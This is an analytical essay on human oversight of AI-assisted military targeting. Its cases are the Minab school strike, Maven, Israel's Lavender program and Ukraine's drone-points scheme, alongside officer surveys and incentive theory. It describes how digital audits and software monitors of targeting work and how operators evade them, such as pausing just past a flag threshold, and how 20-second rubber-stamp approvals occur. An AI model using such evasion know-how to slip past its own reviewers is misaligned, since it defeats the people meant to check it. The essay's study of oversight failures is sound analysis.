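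An American senator said there was "no reason to believe that targeting had AI involvement at all", though she wanted to know for a fact, according to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*. The reports about Maven are strong reason to think she was wrong. Iran told the UN Security Council in November that the United States had used Maven and Anthropic's Claude that day to prioritise targets and provide coordinates. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports that Iran based this claim on published reports, so it isn't independent evidence. Iran is also a party to the war. Even if Claude did help with the day's targets, that wouldn't show that it helped choose the school.

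Minab is therefore weak evidence that anyone skipped a required check. People took part at several stages, but the public accounts don't include how long any of them looked at the site or what they saw. The public can't tell whether a reviewer pressed a key without looking or every reviewer conscientiously checked a file that was out of date.

Outsiders could check a fair amount about the outcome. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. Reuters found archived copies of the school's website. The munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones examined images and video for Reuters and thought several explosive weapons, probably air-delivered, had struck at nearly the same time. He cautioned that investigators would normally want weapon fragments before assigning responsibility.

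The death toll is less certain. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 students. Other Iranian figures went up to 180. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any of the numbers.

Lawyers have to decide what the attackers knew from the same outside evidence. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and its failure "went beyond negligence". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued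 that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after such attacks. The satellite images prove that the information was available, but showing what a particular officer did with it would require Centcom's internal records and testimony from the people who used them.

### What happened to the watchers

Several American bodies observe military conduct so that the Secretary of Defense and Congress don't have to rely on what commanders tell them. Most of these bodies lost staff or leaders in 2025 and 2026.

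The Pentagon's office of operational testing checks whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. Its tests can give a commander the software's error rate, which he needs to interpret an operator's approvals. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

The Biden administration built up the civilian-harm offices after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Before an attack, their staff mapped the civilians nearby and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. According to the Los Angeles Times, the cuts left fewer than 20 people across several teams, about a tenth of the earlier staff, and reduced Centcom's team from ten to one.

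At half an hour per target, ten people on 12-hour shifts could review 1,000 targets in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the cuts, because such reviews were routine but never mandatory, and planners also chose not to involve the team. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg were less sure that a review would have raised doubts about the school.

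Hegseth also removed the top Judge Advocates General, the senior lawyers of the armed services. Representative Thomas Massie cited the removals in a resolution to impeach Hegseth and linked them to the bombing in Minab. The removals were public, but the link to the bombing is Massie's argument, and no published evidence shows that different lawyers would have stopped the strike. Senior lawyers supervise the military lawyers who advise commanders and don't usually examine individual targets themselves. Removing them may still affect what the lawyers below them are willing to object to.

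Allam reports that the administration also fired inspectors general, officials who investigate waste and misconduct from inside government departments. It fired the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, but his office still takes complaints, including Ramsbottom's.

Monitoring hasn't stopped altogether. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), although that count left out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Centcom held a symposium on civilian harm in October 2026, and its commander told Congress that he was giving the subject more attention. But a count of deaths records outcomes months after the strikes, whereas the civilian-harm teams could have questioned a target before it was struck.

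### Do digital records make monitoring easier?

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to the records it can keep. An artillery officer in an earlier war might have left a map reference and a few words in a notebook. If he misread the map, investigators had to rely on his memory and honesty. A targeting program can save the image an officer saw, the software version and the time of every keystroke, and an auditor on another continent can replay them. A computer can search a million entries for reviews that lasted under ten seconds. If some Pentagon personnel did know within hours that an American missile had hit the school, good records were probably part of the reason.

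Auditors don't need to replay every recording. Suppose one approval in ten is nominal and an auditor can recognise a nominal review from the recording. If he picks 29 recordings at random, the chance that he finds at least one nominal review is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. At half an hour each, that takes less than 15 hours. If only one approval in a hundred is nominal, he needs 299 recordings and about 150 hours for the same chance.

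Random samples are good for discovering a unit's bad habits, but much less useful for preventing one terrible mistake. An auditor who picked 29 of 1,000 targets at random just before the war would have had a 2.9% chance of picking the school.

Software can check every target, though. After Minab, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If such a program flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, people could spend half an hour on each flagged target and finish in 25 hours, while the whole list would take 500. This may be the best argument for digital monitoring, but so far the evidence comes from one anonymous source, and no error rates have been published.

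The weak points are people and organisation. The 2019 note about the school was a correct digital record, but it didn't help because it was in one system and the planners used another. Someone also has to want to read the logs, and the unit that keeps them may have something to hide. Operators who know that the computer flags any review under ten seconds can wait eleven seconds without reviewing more carefully.

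The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a more general reason for doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He starts from the economics of AI, in which a decision requires data, a prediction, a judgment about what matters, and an action. Prediction here means filling in any missing information, such as what a building is. AI makes prediction cheaper. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, people use more of it and the other ingredients become more valuable, so AI increases the need for good data and sound human judgment.

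Businesses can often meet that need because they work in stable conditions, under shared rules and with many past cases to learn from. Armies fight rarely and face enemies who try to deceive them, and their own members often disagree about goals. Lindsay expects armies to compensate by adding procedures, data standards and support staff until the administration becomes unmanageable. The machine replaces some clerks, but other people have to keep its information current and settle disagreements about what it should do.

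Maven gives some idea of what he means. It combines more than 150 data inputs, some of which could contradict each other. Palantir has staff with high-level clearances inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. A superior who wants to know why a target was wrong may have to question the analyst, the database managers, the contractor and the operator, each of whom can reasonably blame another.

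Lindsay was too pessimistic about how much armies could automate. He wrote that the conditions in which automation works best are very hard to meet in war, yet Centcom has since used Maven to help plan a thousand strikes in a day. His warning about complexity has held up better. According to Bloomberg, Maven sped up work on target lists, but data upkeep and the division of responsibility for checking the data failed.

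He might still be wrong about the trend. Programs that find contradictions between databases reduce the administrative work of keeping them consistent, and newer ones will probably be better at it. But somebody then has to find out what they miss. Lindsay retells the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only after people have used and repaired it in the field, and that nobody could test the shield realistically before the war it was for. Targeting software is easier to test, because analysts can run it on old target lists and compare the results with recent photographs. That takes staff and time, and the Pentagon's operational testing office has about half as many people as it had at the start of 2025.

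## The professional interests of officers, operators and services

In the inspection game, the operator weighed the rule's value to her (m) against her gain from skipping the check (g). In a real unit, both depend on how the check affects her authority, her career, her legal position and the soldiers she is trying to protect. These interests conflict, and they change with rank. A general may sincerely defend a rule that his operators find a nuisance, or may want to shorten a check that they would rather keep.

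### Who wants the check, from the operator up

The operator looking at the farmhouse has good reasons to examine it. Her name goes into the log, she may face an inquiry if the missile kills a family, and she has seen the software make mistakes. But a platoon may be taking fire near the house, and she may know the people in it. The wish to protect one's own troops is probably the most powerful reason to oppose a slow review, and it is strongest in the lower ranks, where people know the soldiers at risk or are at risk themselves.

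Ukraine's drone crews are often in danger. One brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit, according to The Cipher Brief, and wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation. Many frontline units are at only 50% to 60% of their full strength. A crew that spends longer on each target spends longer within the enemy's reach. Moving crews away from the front could reduce this danger without removing them from the decision. Ukraine's near-term goal is to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would keep a human judging the target. Full autonomy is the longer-term aim, and jamming makes it more attractive.

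Fear of legal trouble can strengthen or weaken the human check on a weapon. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for an outcome she did not really control. An operator who worries about this may look harder at each target, or she may prefer a weapon that doesn't need her approval. The fear may also be weak, since nobody faced discipline after the Patriot shootdowns.

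The human check on targets is part of a unit commander's authority. If a program picks the targets and his operators only confirm them, he commands rather little. But he also wants to be promoted, and his superiors judge him on a few years of results. They can count the launchers his unit destroyed, but not the strikes he called off after a second look. Promotion by results matters most at his level because he also sets how fast the operators work.

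A combatant commander has more interest in speed, because delays in the target list can spoil an opening attack. He also has to answer to the Secretary of Defense and Congress if something goes badly wrong, so he has more reason to want checks on the most sensitive targets than on routine ones, such as one truck among hundreds.

The armed services have budgets and traditional roles to defend. An air force led mostly by pilots has an interest in keeping pilots in the cockpit, but not necessarily in having them check targets carefully. Funding now favours autonomy. According to GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, the White House wants to "aggressively adopt" AI across the armed forces and the Pentagon has ordered an "AI-first" force. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give a four-star general and a large staff a direct interest in fielding autonomous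 weapons.

### What senior officers told Lushenko

Most of the evidence on these interests comes from what soldiers say in surveys. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Future American generals and admirals come from this group. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the full results. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), puts the sample at nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings.

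Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had it. The officers rated their trust in each system from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

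| Change in the system | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy replaces control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation replaces none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection replaces strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

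Removing the human lowered trust by about a third of a step on the original scale, while the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by more than a whole step. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, which is above the midpoint, compared with 0.68 for shared control. These averages include harmless uses such as relaying messages, and combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by about another 0.12. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they seem to have wanted a person involved, but not as much human control as possible.

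International regulation raised trust by about as much as full autonomy lowered it. Regulation raised trust regardless of who imposed it. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference too small to support Lushenko's emphasis on international regulation. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted it more, although this result was only weakly significant. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

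That would make outside rules useful to an officer, but regulating a weapon is different from inspecting the person who uses it. An officer who wants an international body to set standards for targeting software may still resent a superior who reviews recordings of her sessions. The survey included no question about this kind of review.

The scenario also told the officers how many civilians would die, which is one of the things the human check is supposed to find out in a real operation. Lushenko presents the study as about strategic decisions in the war room, but the scenario describes a technology that the Army uses in battle, so the results are more relevant to human-control rules than the title implies. They are still the opinions of a small convenience sample, given without the fatigue or fear of a crisis.

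### Approving systems they do not trust

Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two colleges in the same month. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that worked at either the tactical or the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline description that specified neither the level nor the oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

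Officers' trust fell most, by 18.8% compared with the baseline, when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight. It fell by 10.5% when humans oversaw those decisions. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than the other three uses, and their support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called this a "trust paradox". Lushenko and others call this use of AI "minotaur warfare", because the machine is the head and the humans are the body. Human-control rules are mainly meant to prevent this kind of warfare.

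He attributes this to social pressure. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their leaders keep telling them that AI will decide future wars. If he is right, officers' distrust does little to stop the military from adopting systems they doubt. A colonel could privately doubt a system, recommend it to her service because everyone expects her to, and leave her operators to cope with it.

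An officer can also have good reasons to support buying a weapon she doesn't yet trust. She might want the Army to test it, or she might expect China to have one. In this experiment, officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow did tend to trust it more. In the conjoint study, however, it made no difference whether the other country with the technology was an adversary or an ally. The "approval" in Lushenko's title refers to questionnaire ratings, and neither experiment recorded an officer approving a real system.

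Junior people may be less wary of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. If those attitudes last, the next generation of unit commanders will value the check less.

### Soldiers who had handled the machines

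*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports four surveys of lower-ranking soldiers by researchers at a US Army armaments laboratory in New Jersey. The surveys took place between December 2023 and September 2024 and had 88, 140, 22 and 10 participants, many of them questioned straight after field exercises. Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would accept one if a human gave permission or pulled the trigger, and others were happy to let AI identify, target and attack. As a group, they were more comfortable with AI that only searched for targets. They wanted an emergency stop, and some answers implied that soldiers would stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully than usual.

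This favors human control, but the soldiers' reasons were mostly practical. They worried about batteries, bad weather, lost connections and friendly fire. A reliable weapon would remove many of these worries and so reduce the soldiers' desire to supervise it.

The soldiers' standards also depended on the question. In written answers they asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians. In a different questionnaire, about how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, the average answer was between 70% and 80%. If the AI's confidence scores were accurate, a soldier who acted on every target scored at 75% would be wrong a quarter of the time. The two sets of answers may have come from different people, and only 22 soldiers answered the second questionnaire, so this is at most weak evidence that people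 set a higher standard in principle than in a particular case.

The same laboratory has also tried to study how soldiers behave. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes research on 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers' analysis suggested that their questionnaire might not measure trust well, partly because some questions were confusing. They also followed units through mock battles and put body cameras and audio recorders on soldiers. Such recordings could show whether soldiers who say they would watch an autonomous weapon closely actually do so, but the researchers had not finished analysing them when they published.

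### Ground controllers who preferred a pilot overhead

An older dispute over drones best illustrates how far stated attitudes and conduct can differ. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers who direct air strikes from the ground and observers who help them. They wanted pilots with "skin in the game", and almost 90% preferred crewed aircraft to drones when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high.

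The drones in question, the Predator and the Reaper, also have human pilots, who work in a control station far from the battle. The controllers were therefore choosing between two humans, and most preferred the one who shared some of the danger. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. In a reply, the think tank CNAS (2018) pointed to a technical reason for the preference: a drone pilot sees the battlefield as if through a straw and can lose the context.

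Critics writing in War on the Rocks objected that the people interviewed may have had little experience with drones. Macdonald and Schneider had partly tested this. On average, only 20% of the strikes their respondents had controlled involved drones. Respondents with more drone experience were slightly keener on drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, replied with strike records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They reported that more than 70% of Reaper strikes in the Libyan city of Sirte were "danger close", meaning so near to friendly forces that the ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly. Some landed within 25 metres. Reapers carry a missile with a small warhead, which makes them useful in a crowded street where a 500-pound bomb would also kill people other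 than the target. They concluded that controllers pick the right tool for the job and that the talk of distrust was misleading.

Their records don't quite prove that. A strike log doesn't record which aircraft the controller would have preferred, and most of these battles came after the survey, when crews had more practice. Across the region, drones flew about a third of the US Air Force's missions but made only about 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. That could reflect distrust, or just that fighters carry more bombs. The drone pilots also had an interest in defending their own reputation.

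Even so, controllers did call in drones at very close range, where most of those surveyed had said they would prefer a crewed aircraft. Officers who tell Lushenko they distrust autonomous strikes might likewise order one if it were the best way to save a platoon. Their answers are evidence of what they value, but not of how much speed or safety they would give up for it.

### Rewarding hits and neglecting checks

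A principal's rewards can change how agents behave without changing their attitudes. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure performance on only some of them. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She spends more time preparing pupils for the test and less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking, which no one can score.

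The agent's time is limited, so whenever she works on the unmeasured task, she gives up reward she could have earned on the measured one. The larger the reward for the measured task, the more she gives up. Holmström and Milgrom concluded, to the surprise of many economists, that if the unmeasured task is important enough, the principal may do better to pay a flat wage and rely on the agent's own willingness to do both.

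Suppose a drone crew needs five minutes to find and strike a target, and one more minute to check it properly. In an hour the crew can make 12 strikes without checks or 10 with them. If each hit earns 6 points, the crew scores 72 points without checks and 60 with them, so it gives up 1.2 points for each of the ten checks. A crew that thinks a proper check is worth 2 points will do it. If the reward doubles to 12 points, the totals become 144 and 120, and the crew gives up 2.4 points per check. The same crew then stops checking, even though its members care about the rule as much as before.

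Giving no points for mistakes hardly changes this. If one target in 20 is false and earns nothing, the hour without checks earns an average of 136.8 points and the hour with checks earns 114, so each check still lowers the total by almost 2.3 points.

Ukraine began testing a scheme of this kind in 2024. Drone units upload video of their strikes, officials verify it, and the units receive points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. In late 2025, killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points, twice the earlier reward. Destroying a tank earned 40, and capturing a soldier earned 120. The government has changed these point values several times to suit its priorities, and may have done so again since. The points go to the unit rather than to the pilot personally, so they appeal most directly to commanders who need more drones.

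The scheme's defenders have a good case. Drones are scarce, and it makes sense to send them to the units that use them best rather than those with the best connections. Video also prevents units from inflating the number of enemy they kill. In Vietnam the US Army judged commanders partly by that number, and most of the generals who answered a later survey said that units had often inflated it. Ukrainian officials can watch each hit and learn from the collected videos which weapons work. The videos could also help an investigator, because a crew that killed a farmer would have to hide the recording or hand it in.

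The scheme awards ten times as many points for a living prisoner as for a dead soldier, partly because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own captured soldiers. It can therefore reward restraint when someone can count the result. But a crew that takes a second look and leaves a farmer alone earns no points, because it has no result to count and no video of a hit.

Some evidence suggests that the points affect conduct. A Ukrainian soldier told the BBC in 2025 that units wasted time trying to claim each other's hits, or collected points by striking vehicles that were already out of action. This is one soldier's complaint, but the theory predicts this sort of behaviour. It doesn't show that crews check their targets less carefully. No published study seems to have compared target checks before and after a unit joined the scheme, or before and after the points for a target rose.

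The invented example may also exaggerate the problem. A pilot who steers a small drone by video has to look at the target anyway, and a crew that wastes a drone on a tractor loses equipment it wanted. The problem should be worse among operators who approve a long list of targets from software, because looking at each target is a separate task for them and someone else supplies the missiles. Armies could make the same mistake without awarding points, by promoting the commanders with the most strikes.

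### Can professional pride protect human control?

Many officers would say that soldiers are not piece workers and that their professional standards will hold. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* makes this argument in full. Society trusts the armed forces with lethal force because their members have expert judgment, accept responsibility for what they do, and discipline one another. An officer who lets software decide whom to kill gives up what makes her a professional. The profession therefore has its own reasons to defend human control, and can write it into doctrine, teach it and enforce it without waiting for politicians.

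Lushenko's results fit this quite well, since senior officers rated shared control above full autonomy. But soldiers also take pride in winning and in bringing their people home, which can conflict with taking a minute to review video. A more serious problem is that an officer can keep her authority without using her judgment. If she approves whatever the software recommends, she still has her rank, her title and the final word. An officer who would strongly oppose a weapon that bypassed her might therefore approve forty targets without examining them.

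The article argues that a profession can learn to take pride in checking. Australian artillery units use a computer to calculate how to aim the guns because it is faster, but before they fire, someone must verify the result by hand against maps and safety limits. The gunners gave up some speed to keep a check that involves real work. The article proposes similar habits for AI, such as planning with the AI switched off and exercises in which officers must catch plausible but bad recommendations from the software.

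This shows that professional standards can preserve a real check, but artillery makes that easier. A second person can find the correct answer on a map and compare it with the computer's, and a gunner who gets it wrong may kill his own side. Other gunners therefore have strong reasons to notice a lazy check and despise it. An operator who glances at a farmhouse works mostly alone, on a question that may have no certain answer, and her mistakes are unlikely to harm her colleagues.

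Professional pride is therefore most likely to help where other professionals can see the work. A unit could have a second operator write down what he sees before he learns the first operator's answer, or it could discuss a few approvals at the end of each shift. Both practices take time away from strikes, which the commander's superiors count.

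## What the rule-setters themselves want

Soldiers judge what a principal wants by promotions, punishments, deadlines and staffing as well as by the text of a rule. If a commander's superiors count his strikes but never ask about his checks, he and his operators can work out what those superiors care about, whatever the written orders require. An operator who skips a required check may therefore be doing what her superiors hope she will do.

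### Sincere, nominal and fair-weather rules

Imagine three defence ministers who issue the same order: a person must watch a minute of video before approving a target.

One minister sincerely wants soldiers to follow her rule requiring human control. She pays for enough reviewers, punishes a unit that skips the check even when nobody outside has noticed, and accepts that some rocket launchers will get away because of the check.

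Another minister wants the order mainly to satisfy outsiders, such as voters, allied governments and the companies that sell him software. A scandal would embarrass him, but he doesn't care how operators spend the minute, so his rule is nominal. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from their real work. Such organisations also avoid inspecting themselves closely, since an inspection would expose the gap between the two. In the inspection game, this minister puts a very low value (B) on finding a breach, so he never inspects and his operators never do the check.

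The remaining minister enforces the order in peacetime as strictly as her sincere colleague. When a war starts and rockets kill forty of her soldiers in a week, she drops it, though she may not have known beforehand that she would.

Soldiers can often spot a nominal rule because nobody spends money on it. They can't tell a sincere rule from a fair-weather one until the rule becomes hard to keep. Clean audits and well-run exercises in peacetime are therefore weak evidence of what a government will want in the first month of a war.

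### The submarine order of December 1941

The United States once had a rule about submarines that it kept only in peacetime. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, and a protocol of 1936 that repeated its terms, forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Americans had reason to take this rule seriously, because Germany's sinking of ships without warning had helped bring them into the First World War.

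On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered the fleet to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". American submarines went on to sink more than 1,100 merchant ships, mostly without warning. In his book about the decision, the historian Joel Holwitt argues that naval leaders had settled on it before the attack, with little civilian involvement. If he is right, the people who would have to enforce the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning had stopped supporting it while it was still officially in force.

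They had practical reasons. A submarine that surfaces to stop a ship gives up its main protection, and a single deck gun or aircraft can then sink it. It also has no room for another ship's crew.

A captain who sank a freighter on sight after 7 December 1941 was obeying orders. During 1942 the Navy replaced nearly a third of its submarine captains, mostly for sinking too little. Their caution probably had little to do with the treaty, since peacetime exercises had taught them above all to avoid detection. Even so, the Navy had to replace captains as well as change their orders to get the conduct it wanted.

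The change also weakened the rule for everyone else. When the Allies tried the German admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, his lawyer obtained a statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but because of Nimitz's statement and a British order, they did not base his sentence on those breaches.

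Much of this could happen again with AI. A government can sincerely support a restriction for years and then abandon it within hours. Its officers may already have prepared the change, and the soldiers who carry it out will be obeying orders, not shirking. Most human-control rules are also easier to drop than the submarine rule, because they are national policy rather than treaty law.

The comparison fails in other ways. The submarine rule was nearly impossible to follow in a war against armed ships and aircraft, whereas reviewing a minute of video takes only a minute, and more staff or better software can shorten the delay. Nobody outside the targeting room notices a skipped check, while a sunken freighter leaves survivors or at least a missing ship. Stark's order was explicit, so every captain knew what had changed, but a headquarters can drop a human check without issuing an order, by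 demanding more targets than its staff can examine.

### What the Israeli army asked of its analysts

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, is largely about whether the army did something like that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the program, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for people with similar habits, such as changing phones often. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

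According to these officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's links to Hamas 90% of the time. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were to treat that much like an order, and they did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the only remaining check on junior targets was to make sure the person was male. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

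The 90% accuracy figure offered weaker protection than it sounds. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. It may not have held, because B. also said that when the army ran short of targets, officers lowered the score at which a person became a target. Checking a sample at one threshold doesn't establish the program's accuracy at a lower one, which would normally be worse because the list would include weaker matches.

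The sources also described how many civilian deaths the army would accept to kill one junior militant. One said up to 15 and another up to 20, while B. recalled a limit that fell to five and then rose again. When the target was a senior commander, the army sometimes accepted more than 100.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation published that December, provides better evidence on this point. It drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached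 ten. The army tightened the rule on 5 November, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In a statement to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

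The claim about prediction is the hardest to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI center described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Three people familiar with the army's systems separately told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group.

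The two sides' accounts of civilian deaths may conflict less than they seem to. An officer can have orders that let him risk killing up to 20 civilians and still have a duty to assess each strike. The army could then truthfully deny that it had approved 20 deaths automatically, and an officer could say, also truthfully, that he was free to accept them. The important question is whether anyone made the assessment, and officers told +972 Magazine that nobody weighed the value of killing a junior militant against the civilians in his house.

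### Shirking or obedience?

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name was obeying superiors who had told him to trust the list. If the army is right about its directives, however, he was shirking. The later investigations suggest that both happened, in different units and at different times.

Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a name from Lavender. Two people told The Washington Post that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a target. But a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction. Another person accepted halving the work as normal in wartime but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

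Suppose that 100 names include ten mistakes and that each independent piece of intelligence exposes 60% of the mistakes that remain. On average, 1.6 mistakes are left after checking against two pieces, four after one, and all ten if nothing is checked. Under these invented numbers, the authorised cut from two pieces to one more than doubled the errors, and the soldiers who then skipped the last check more than doubled them again. The leadership would be responsible for the first increase, and the soldiers and whoever tolerated what they did would be responsible for the second.

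Practice varied a lot between units. Some officers told Kingsley that they would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army answered that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The differences between units are evidence that there was no army-wide order to accept every name, but they also suggest that nobody enforced the stricter standard.

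The superiors' other demands all encouraged speed. B. recalled constant pressure for more targets and said of his superiors, "They really shouted at us." Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. On 8 October the high command set a cap of 500 on the number of civilians that strikes could endanger each day. It meant the cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The cap lasted two days, and nothing replaced it.

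The pressure may have started higher up. According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, the army's chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When the general replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said he didn't care about targets and told him to bomb whatever he could. TRT is a Turkish state broadcaster relaying a later +972 Magazine report, so this is only an allegation. If it is true, the prime minister told the army to ignore a rule after learning that it was limiting the bombing.

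Lack of staff doesn't fully explain the short reviews. About 300 soldiers worked in the army's target center, according to The Washington Post. If they had worked 12-hour shifts and done nothing else, they could have spent five minutes on each of 37,000 names in less than a day, or half an hour on each in just over five days. But they had plenty of other work, and five hours per name would have taken them more than seven weeks, so they couldn't have reviewed everyone thoroughly at that pace. The army could still have chosen longer reviews and fewer targets. Another of the magazine's sources defended the army's choice, saying that it wasn't worth using manpower on junior militants.

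Superiors who wanted the stricter check would also have looked for breaches and punished them. By December 2024 the army was known to have fired only two officers over the air campaign, for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and it had charged nobody. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews. Without those counts, the army could not find out which analysts were making mistakes.

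On this evidence, most of the short reviews look like obedience, with some shirking that commanders tolerated. One officer described doing something that was neither obedience nor shirking. He told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to a program that tracked when targets were at home, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He apparently had the authority to do this, and he had a good idea of what his superiors wanted.

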